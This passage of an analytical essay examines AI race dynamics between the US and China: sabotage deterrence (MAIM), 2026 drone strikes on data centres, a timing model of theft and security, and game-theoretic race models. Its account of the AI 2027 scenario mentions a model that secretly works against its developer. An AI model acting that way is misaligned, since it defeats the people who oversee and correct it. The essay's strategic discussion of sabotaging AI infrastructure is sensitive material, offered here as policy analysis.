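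The argument depends mostly on the first premise, because China has little reason to risk a war if it expects to stay only a few months behind. The short gap between the best closed and open models makes that expectation reasonable for now. Delaney notes that China might also steal the weights of successive American models, although its shortage of chips would limit what it could do with them. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and if they are wrong, China may notice the danger too late to act.

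The later premises affect each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. But if Washington expects that it would have to back down, it may decide not to race, and the threat will have worked without any sabotage.

### What a threat of sabotage needs

David Abecassis set out conditions for a successful threat in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of advanced AI, though the essay gives only his own views. Applied to AI, his conditions are:

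1. A state cannot build the dangerous system without crossing a particular line.
2. Its rivals can tell when it crosses the line.
3. They can explain clearly where the line is.
4. They are able to carry out their threat.
5. They are willing to carry it out.
6. The harm they threaten outweighs what the state would gain by going ahead.
7. The state's leaders weigh costs against benefits when they decide.

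Abecassis finds that MAIM has trouble with most of these. One problem is circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will make states accept inspections, but rivals need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Abecassis sees a way out only if rivals threaten targets they can already observe, such as ordinary data centres or property unrelated to AI. The other side would probably treat that as blackmail.

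### Whether rivals can see the danger coming

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold focuses on the second condition in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things for a foreign government to count, but they may be a poor measure of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials and many AI developers by releasing R1, a strong model developed with much less money and equipment than leading American ones. Counting chips could also cause a false alarm if China stockpiled them for a national cloud service and Washington mistook this for a bid for superintelligence. American analysts also misjudged the first Soviet bomb by relying on incorrect uranium figures.

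Arnold gives three more reasons for pessimism. A breakthrough may come faster than spies can report and leaders can decide. The work is spread across at least a dozen companies in the United States alone. Spying to monitor a project looks much like spying to copy it, so the surveillance that MAIM requires could raise tensions.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose a country has 20 large data centres and uses one of them for a bid for superintelligence. A foreign intelligence service recognises the real project 90% of the time and mistakes an ordinary data centre for it 10% of the time. On average, it would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

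Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence and would push frightened states towards early attacks even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They also say that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not make AI easier to observe, but a government that has prepared an attack and promised to use it can do more damage when it misreads the evidence.

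Foreign governments could watch one consolidated project more easily than a dozen companies, but they would learn less from it if it stopped selling its models to the public.

### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line for sabotage at an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human involvement. Abecassis objects in a MIRI essay that this leaves almost no margin for error, since the dangerous system might follow soon after. Companies are also automating their research a little at a time, so a state could approach the line in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. An earlier line would be hard to define, because a model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research. Developers can also give a model new abilities after training, including some they did not foresee.

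In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others. If he is right, there may never be a moment when one country is about to dominate the rest.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold by taking down the power grid. Delaney makes the same point about Russian aircraft, which would probably intrude further into NATO airspace if Russia were certain that nobody would shoot them down.

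These examples show that a threat need not be precise. But a government that brings down a power grid knows it is committing a hostile act, whereas an AI company automates its research to save money and beat its competitors. Its government may not realise that a rival sees this as a provocation. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that talks between governments could make the line clearer over time, and that early, minor sabotage would also show where it is. Sabotage is a poor signal, however, if the victim mistakes it for an engineering fault.

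Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could observe these more easily, but such a rule would also prevent much useful AI. Its purpose would be to prevent advanced AI from being developed at all, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to allow development that doesn't threaten other states.

### How much a delay would deter

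Sabotage might slow an AI project without stopping it. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training. If they save one each day and notice tampering after ten days, they can return to the last good copy and lose about ten days' work. Abecassis points out that even Stuxnet damaged only a small share of Iran's centrifuges, and that AI hardware varies more and has many different owners. In war games he took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides slowed down but kept going.

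Physical damage would take longer to repair, because a saved copy of a model can't replace the chips that trained it. The most extreme option would be a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics over a wide area. Delaney thinks this could set American AI back by years. But it would also be a nuclear attack on the whole country, so a threat to do it just to slow a research project would be hard to believe.

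In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, raised the further problem that a state may see little to lose by ignoring the threat. Obeying means giving up its programme, while ignoring the threat only risks losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful even if the state goes ahead, because the state would have to spend research money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. They add that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

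A state that tries to build superintelligence and fails is worse off than if it had not tried, since it loses its investment and may end up at war. But if sabotage has a 70 per cent chance of success, the leader still has a 30 per cent chance of reaching superintelligence first. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting security or world dominance might accept those odds. A greater expected advantage therefore gives rivals more reason to threaten sabotage, but also gives the leader more reason to risk it.

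### Escalation and the nuclear comparison

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also doubted that either country could destroy the other's AI infrastructure without nuclear weapons, because the attacker would have to hit hundreds of sites. The number of possible targets is growing. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) counted nearly 3,000 American data centres under construction or planned in late 2025. An attacker would not have to hit them all, since only the largest can train leading models, but the United States could then try to assemble enough chips from the remaining centres.

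They worried most that a war would start by mistake. Each side would study the other's research anxiously and might attack because it feared the other was about to. The result, they wrote, "could be a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, and that sabotage is self-defence. That argument might justify an attack morally, but it would not stop the victim from retaliating.

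The escalation ladder is a better answer. Limited operations can sometimes replace a war, as in Schram's models of hassling, though in those models they can also embolden the rival. Leaders may also decide to do nothing, as the Americans did about China's bomb in 1964. AI might frighten leaders more than that bomb did, but the argument depends on this assumption, which nobody has yet been able to test.

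Critics also reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, neither superpower could destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, so neither gained by striking first. Mazarr argues that MAIM "inverts" this logic because it depends on states being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems work differently and say they drew the parallel to help explain the idea. They argue that sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody retaliates afterwards or can prove who did it. They consider the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear development a closer comparison.

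That assessment dates from September 2025, before the second war with Iran. The Iranian case is good evidence that states attack programmes they fear, but much weaker evidence that the result is stable. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

Mazarr proposes that the two governments promise not to attack each other's AI, and that they protect the industry by hiding, dispersing and strengthening its facilities. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND proposal, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over trying to limit the pace of AI. Under MAIM, such precautions could provoke rivals, who may take them as preparation for a secret bid. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might even advise against RAND's highest level of computer security, so that foreign spies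 can see what a project is doing. Those spies could then also steal the project's models.

### The data centre attacks of 2026

While this argument continued, several governments began to attack data centres for other reasons. Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second war against Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) sites in the United Arab Emirates. A third site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* calls this the first deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centres, but it is less certain that Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. Another drone reportedly struck an Amazon site in Bahrain on 1 April.

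The drones damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. In September, AWS said it was still "unable to restore access to the resources and data" stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. The United States responded to the Iranian attacks by striking one of Iran's data centres, according to Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*.

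Russia began striking data centres in Kyiv in mid-September. It had destroyed a Ukrainian government backup centre in February 2022, but had never attacked commercial centres on this scale, according to RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»*, a Russian account of the campaign. On 23 September about 100,000 households had internet problems. Several television channels went off the air that week, and a bank's services faltered. The data company Cosmonova closed its centre permanently after two strikes in one day, but lost no customer data because it had copies elsewhere, according to RBC-Ukraine.

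Ukraine retaliated in October by striking data centres belonging to Yandex, which provides much of Russia's internet search, mapping, taxi and payment services. América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios* dates the strikes to 8 October at Sasovo, 9 October at Kaluga and 11 October at Vladimir. Yandex had practised for losing one of its six data centres, but Ukraine hit three in four days. Two were still out of action in mid-October, according to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*. Ukraine later struck a centre at Balakovo belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and another in St Petersburg that served the social network VKontakte. A Sberbank executive said the attack had not affected the bank's services.

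The strikes on Yandex probably did the most damage to AI research. Sasovo housed two of the company's three supercomputers, which run on American A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace because of sanctions. It isn't clear how many of the chips survived. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the attacks are likely to set Russian AI back but have almost no effect on the global race, since Russia is already behind the leaders, by three to five years according to one Russian university.

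### What the attackers wanted

None of these governments is publicly known to have attacked to slow frontier AI. Iran was retaliating, and it wanted to impose economic losses on the Gulf states and the companies doing business there. Mehr News, an Iranian agency, defended the strikes by saying that the sites supported American military operations. Russia likewise said that the Kyiv centres served Ukraine's armed forces. Ukrainian officials found no sign that the strikes had damaged military communications, and analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, quoted by RBC-Ukraine, thought Russia was mainly trying to weaken Ukraine's economy. Ukraine wanted to disrupt Russian military planning and communications, and to show that it could retaliate with similar attacks.

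The military reasons are plausible because armed forces now rent computing from companies that also serve civilians. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that AWS hosts Maven, an American military AI system, and that Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield system on a public cloud. A data centre can therefore be a lawful target. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war quoted by Antena 3, says that the data centre must make an effective contribution to military operations and that destroying it must bring a concrete military advantage. Fear of what an AI model might be able to do in two years would be a much weaker legal basis for an attack.

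Iran came closest to threatening frontier AI. On 31 March state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as future targets. Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi by OpenAI and its partners, and in September officials were reportedly reconsidering the project. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables in the region would be targets if the fighting resumed. These threats may have changed where companies build, but Iran made them to pressure its enemies during a war and did not demand a limit on what American AI could do.

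The attacks show that data centres are easy to hit. They are large and immobile, and one drone with a fairly light explosive can cause lasting damage. A strike on the power or cooling equipment can shut down a data centre even if its servers are intact. Most security standards for the industry deal with intruders on the ground. According to a Scientific American article reproduced by Interfax-Ukraine, screens and nets could shield exposed equipment, but aviation law generally forbids companies to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission.

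But all the attackers were already at war with their targets or with those targets' allies. Ukraine had little more to fear from Russia in October than in September. If China attacked a data centre in Virginia in peacetime, it would start a war between two nuclear powers, and the events of 2026 are very weak evidence about whether it would do that.

### How backups and location change the risk

A company can recover from an attack much more easily if it has prepared another site. The Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. When a Russian strike destroyed its Kyiv centre on 23 September, only about one customer in 20 was affected. The distance between copies of data matters as much as the number of copies. DW reports that a 2021 fire at a data centre in Strasbourg took down more than 3.6 million websites, and that many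 customers lost their data permanently because their backups were in the same building.

War makes nearby backups less reliable, because an enemy that can strike one site can often strike others near it. Russian law made this worse for Yandex by requiring companies to keep data in Russia. Much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure runs on Amazon's cloud and can move abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*. But a foreign site helps only if it is safer. The American companies that built in the Gulf for its land and cheap energy put their equipment within range of Iranian drones.

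Training an advanced model is harder to move than a website because, even if the weights are backed up, the developer still needs thousands of chips working together. The developer can divide the work among several sites if the connections between them are fast enough. If five equal sites would finish a training run in 100 days and an attack destroys one at the start, the other four would finish in 125 days, provided they can carry on without it. If all the chips were at one site, destroying it would stop the run until the developer rebuilt the site or found chips elsewhere.

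Dividing a training run among several sites has drawbacks even if nobody attacks. Exchanging results between sites slows the run, and the developer has to staff, supply and guard every site. Foreign governments would also find the project harder to observe, as an article in AI Frontiers warned. Mazarr would accept that in return for making a first strike less tempting. It is a serious problem for MAIM, because rivals would find it harder to tell whether the project was dangerous and to stop it if it was.

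## How theft, sabotage and security change the timing of a race

Theft, sabotage and security can all affect the same race, and their effects do not just add up. A simple timing model helps show how they combine. A state finishes at the later of two dates: its know-how date, when it has worked out how to build the technology, and its hardware date, when it has the plants, materials or chips to build it. All the numbers in the example are invented for illustration.

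### A worked example

The leader finishes in month 24. The follower has the hardware in month 34 and the know-how in month 36, so it finishes in month 36, 12 months after the leader. The two states then begin to interfere with each other.

| Step | Leader finishes | Follower's know-how | Follower's hardware | Follower finishes | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 24 | 36 | 34 | 36 | 12 |
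| Follower steals research | 24 | 28 | 34 | 34 | 10 |
| Leader tightens security | 26.4 | 28 | 34 | 34 | 7.6 |
| Follower sabotages the leader | 29.4 | 28 | 34 | 34 | 4.6 |
| Leader retaliates | 29.4 | 28 | 39 | 39 | 9.6 |

The theft saves the follower eight months of research but brings its finishing date forward by only two, because it still has to wait for hardware, as the Soviet Union had to wait for uranium. Tighter security then slows the leader by a tenth, or 2.4 months, and sabotage delays it by three more. The leader's retaliation delays the follower because it hits the follower's hardware. A five-month delay to the follower's research would not have changed its finishing date, since the theft allows that research to finish six months before the hardware is ready.

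Security rules can shorten a leader's lead by more than the theft they prevent would. If the new rules had stopped the theft altogether, the leader would have finished in month 26.4 and the follower in month 36, a lead of 9.6 months. Without the rules, the theft would have left a lead of 10 months. Strict security is most valuable against a rival that lacks only know-how. If the follower's hardware had been ready by month 28, the theft would have cut the lead to four months, and preventing it would have been well worth the delay the rules caused.

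With AI, know-how and hardware are harder to separate because a better method needs fewer chips. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Suppose the follower's chips arrive at a steady rate and the stolen method halves the number it needs. The date by which it has enough chips then moves from month 34 to month 17, it finishes in month 28, and the theft alone cuts the lead to four months. How much a theft matters can therefore depend on whether it also reduces the need for hardware.

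### One theft and continuing access

Stolen methods can also help with later models for a limited time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some methods to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years.

In the example, the know-how date of month 28 would fit a single theft in month 16. Without theft, the follower needs 36 months for research that takes the leader 24, so it works at two-thirds of the leader's pace. If it steals everything the leader knows in month 16, it draws level. The leader would need eight more months to finish the research. The follower needs 12, so it finishes in month 28.

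The gap starts to reopen as soon as the theft ends, because the follower still works more slowly. Each month it falls another third of a month's work behind. When the leader completes its research in month 24, the follower still needs four more months.

A later theft saves more time, since there is more to steal. In this example, a complete theft in month *t* gives the follower the know-how in month 36 − *t*/2. A theft in month 8 saves four months of research, and one in month 16 saves eight. A spy service that expects only one opportunity should therefore wait from month 8 until month 16 if it thinks it is more likely than not to still have access.

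Continuing access removes this dilemma. A source who passes on all the leader's results a month late keeps the follower one month behind, however slow its own researchers are, and gives it the know-how in month 25. If the leader catches the source in month 16, the follower keeps what it has but returns to its own pace, and doesn't have the know-how until month 29.5. Counterintelligence can restore part of a lead even after years of successful spying. Catching the source would not change the follower's finishing date here, because the follower has to wait for hardware until month 34 either way.

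### Budgets, secrecy and time for safety

The example so far leaves out most of what governments do when they are frightened. They may increase a programme's budget, as Iraq did after the Osirak raid. If the follower spent enough to repair its hardware five months sooner, it would cancel the effect of the leader's retaliation. Spending the money on more researchers would gain it nothing, because it will already have the know-how before the hardware is ready.

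The leader may also spend much more than a tenth of its time on secrecy. At the highest levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect developers to need isolated buildings, government vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They think that protecting methods would disrupt daily work more than protecting weights, since weights are files that a company can lock up, while researchers carry methods in their heads. Secrecy may also make a rival speed up, because a rival that can no longer see how the leader is doing may assume the worst.

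A lead also gives a developer time to test its system before anyone else has one. If the leader spends half its lead on safety tests, a 12-month lead allows six months of testing and a 4.6-month lead allows just over two.

### How information about rivals affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

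A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. If e is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's skill, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ (delta). To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will not try to overtake as long as

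s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. A smaller lead or greater enmity makes the leader less careful.

The model does not measure leads in months, but an arbitrary conversion shows what the earlier example could mean for safety. If each month of lead counts as 0.05 of skill and enmity is 0.8, a leader with a 12-month lead chooses a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25 per cent chance of disaster. With a 4.6-month lead, the chance rises to about 71 per cent. If retaliation restores the lead to 9.6 months, it falls to 40 per cent.

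Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | High enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | Lower enmity, and skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% | 67% |

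In both columns, the race is safest when teams know neither their own skill nor each other's, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take risks. In the second column, where enmity is low, knowing each other's skill is safer than knowing only their own, because a leader who can see that its rival is well behind has less to fear.

These are averages, and a particular piece of intelligence can have the opposite effect. News that the rival is close should make the leader hurry, while news that it is far behind should let the leader slow down. But governments may not slow down. The Manhattan Project continued after Groves's team learned that Germany was far from building a bomb.

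The risk also depends on the number of teams. With full information and both e and μ set at 1, the chance of disaster is 83 per cent with five teams and 67 per cent with two. This is an argument for merging a country's AI companies, but the foreign rival would remain, and the merger might increase enmity towards it.

The model is deliberately simple. It leaves out theft and sabotage, and each team chooses its level of safety only once. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, although testing sometimes finds faults that would have caused longer delays later. The model is much more useful for explaining why a shrinking lead is dangerous than for estimating how dangerous it is.

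### The Manhattan Trap

A leader that prevents theft may face attack instead. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence could dominate the others, and that governments know it. Rivals can keep pace with the leader's project if they can steal from it, but otherwise they may attack it, and a centralised project gives them a single target.

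They see three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The state might hide its progress, which is difficult when the work needs enormous data centres. Or its rivals might think they could still win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would be better off holding back, and that each would do so if it trusted the other. They call this a trust dilemma. Supporters of racing see something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out that view in order to criticise it. The two sets of payoffs show where the disagreement lies:

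| Outcome for one state | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| It alone holds back | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back if p is above one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. Even quite poor inspections could provide that much confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better even if the other side is certain to hold back.

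The argument depends on whether a state would rather win the race alone than have nobody race, and the numbers themselves mean little. Katzke and Futerman rank winning alone far lower than nobody racing because the winner might first have to fight a war, then might lose control of its AI, and even if it kept control might see a few people use the AI to seize power at home. Leaders who were confident that they could avoid all this would prefer to win alone. The argument is strongest against people who accept that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, and weaker against leaders who expect to control it easily.

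The paper also shows that information can make a race safer. Although a state may take less care when it learns that a rival is close, it may stop building if it learns that the rival is not building at all. In one example, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, it builds. Inspections that convinced it that the chance of China building superintelligence was below 10 per cent would reverse that decision.

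Theft and sabotage could make such inspections harder. Katzke and Futerman rely mainly on the size of the data centres, and they acknowledge that verification would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. Fear of sabotage encourages developers to disperse their chips, and stolen methods may reduce the number they need.

### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to imagine these moves in sequence. In the scenario, the leading American company, OpenBrain, starts about six months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China begins to merge its AI research into a national project with a huge data centre at the Tianwan nuclear power station. Chinese spies think they may be able to steal OpenBrain's weights only once, so China's leaders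 must decide whether to steal the current model's weights or wait for a better model.

In the AI 2027 scenario, Chinese spies wait until February 2027, then steal the weights of an American model called Agent-2. The US president retaliates by authorising cyberattacks on DeepCent, a Chinese AI company. By then, 40 per cent of China's AI computing is at the Tianwan site, which is isolated from outside networks and divided into separate compartments, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage.

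The theft narrows the gap only temporarily. By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and advancing at half its pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. At those speeds, the gap would grow to four months by December. In August the Americans also catch China's last spy, who had been passing on OpenBrain's methods. Russia steals methods too, but has no major project that could use them.

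Soon afterwards, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model is working against the company, and they ask for a pause. The evidence is circumstantial, and with a lead of only two months, a pause seems too risky. Armstrong and colleagues had described the same pressure in their model of a race.

The numbers on sabotage come from Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario:

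| Effect of sabotage on research speed | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American attacks slow DeepCent by | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by | 2% | 3% | 5% |

A 40 per cent slowdown would mean that DeepCent took five months to do three months' work. The centralised site therefore resists sabotage at first but much less well by the end of the year. Dean expects the leader to gain most from sabotage because its AI is better at hacking. If he is right, a follower that starts a sabotage contest might fall further behind, which is a problem for any plan that depends on the weaker side's threats.

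None of this is evidence that events will go this way. In autumn 2026, the fictional date of the theft was still in the future. The scenario treats its forecasts for 2027 as much less certain than those for earlier years, with progress that year plausibly five times slower or faster than described. In July 2025, its median forecast for an important milestone was moved back by 1.5 years. The American advisory of September 2026 on distillation also accused six separate Chinese companies rather than one national project.

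The estimates of security rest partly on polls at two workshops. At one, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would probably steal an American company's most advanced weights before 2030. At the other, ten people gave an average chance of 47 per cent that the US government would discover such a theft within a month, and Dean raised this figure to fit the scenario. People who attend AI security workshops know the subject, but they may also be more worried about theft than other experts. Another scenario from the same group, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, also assumes that China steals Agent-2, so it does not test whether such a theft is likely.

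*AI 2027* is most useful as a worked example of how theft, sabotage and security might interact. Its outcome depends heavily on China being short of chips and succeeding only once in stealing model weights. If China could keep stealing new models, or get enough chips to run them, the gap might not reopen.

### Whether threats of sabotage slow a race

Supporters of MAIM expect the fear of sabotage to make states hold back. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs show how this could work. A state that races alone gets 4, compared with 3 if nobody races. Suppose successful sabotage reduces its payoff to 2, the same as in an ordinary race. If sabotage succeeds with probability q, the average payoff from racing alone is 4 − 2q. That is less than 3 when q is above one-half, so a state facing such a threat would do better to hold back if its rival did too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also include carefully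 designed deterrence among the alternatives to racing, but warn that fear of a rival's AI could lead to a preventive war.

The opposite view is that threats make states work faster and more secretly. If a state can lower q below one-half by moving underground, dispersing its chips or concealing its progress, racing becomes attractive again. It may also try to finish before its rival is ready to attack. In the scenario, China centralises and isolates its project partly because it fears American cyberattacks, although it has not yet suffered a serious one.

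Which effect is stronger depends largely on what triggers the attack. If a rival will attack only when a state takes a particular step, such as handing all its research over to AI, the state can avoid the attack by not taking that step, and it gains nothing by taking it sooner. If the danger grows with time, finishing sooner lowers the risk. For example, a leader that faces a 5 per cent chance of a crippling attack every month and needs 24 months to finish has a 29 per cent chance of avoiding one. If it drops its safety tests and finishes in 18 months, that chance rises to 40 per cent. A vague threat, or one that a rival carries out on suspicion alone, is therefore more likely to speed up a race than one tied to a visible act.

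There is little direct evidence on either side. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who fell behind regularly turned to military conflict, but players risk much less than governments do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Such a war would also interrupt chip supplies and delay everyone's hardware.

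Both claims about sabotage could be true of the same race. In the worked example, the leader finishes 5.4 months later than it would have without interference and the follower three months later, so the race is slower. But the leader spends the extra time on security checks and repairs, and its lead shrinks from 12 months to 9.6, which leaves it less time to test what it has built.
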